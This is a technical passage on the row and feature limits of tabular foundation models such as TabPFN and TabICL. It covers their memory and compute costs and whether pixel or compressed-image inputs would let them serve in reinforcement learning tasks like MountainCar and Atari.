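The table below lists the input sizes that the models' developers tested or recommend. The models may still run on larger inputs. The figures for TabICL come from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026).

| Model | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, second version (used by ICR-RL) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabICL | 500,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
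| TabPFN-3 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The second version of TabPFN keeps separate vectors for different features in a row, so comparing rows takes longer when there are more features. TabICL and TabPFN-3 first compress each row into a single vector, so the time needed to compare rows depends only on the number of rows. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes the resources its model needs for inference as moderate, but very large tables still take a lot of memory. Processing a table with a million rows and 500 features takes about 250 gigabytes of main memory, and using a disk instead makes it about four times slower.

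With a limit of a million rows, small tasks no longer fill the context. The MountainCar experiment produces at most 50,000 transitions, so the agent could keep them all without a replacement rule. Computation then becomes the limit. TabPFN-3 took about 107 seconds to build a cache for a million rows on an H100 processor, so ten rounds of relabelling would need about 18 minutes for the caches alone. Prior Labs also requires users of its hosted service to subsample the rows of tables with more than 200 million cells. At 6,000 features, that allows about 33,000 rows.

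### Images

An Atari screen has 7,056 pixels, slightly more than the recommended limit of 6,000 features. Li and colleagues' timings suggest that prediction would also be slow. On their narrowest table, which had 4,186 columns, TabPFN-3.5 took 0.76 seconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 10 million frames with one decision every four frames would take about 22 days.

Raising the feature limit would not be enough, because TabPFN has no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-3 with raw pixels as table columns. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the model reached 98.6% accuracy with 2,000 examples per digit, slightly behind a convolutional network trained on the same images. On small colour photographs with 12,288 values each, it reached only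 11.2% with 100 examples for each of 100 classes, compared with 1% for random guessing.

TabPFN-3 spreads the columns of a wide table over several copies of the model, and in the photograph test about half the values went unused. To check whether this caused the low accuracy, Nakerst and colleagues compressed each photograph to 200 numbers, which every copy could use. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, so they attribute the low accuracy to the model's lack of spatial knowledge instead.

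A pre-trained image network could supply that knowledge, as Schiff and colleagues propose. In one benchmark that Prior Labs used, a frozen network turns each image into a list of numbers, which a further step reduces to 30. A table with 30 columns is well within every model's limits. In RL, however, the compression could remove something small but important, such as the ball in Breakout. The agent could then be unable to tell a good position from a bad one, even with a million stored transitions.
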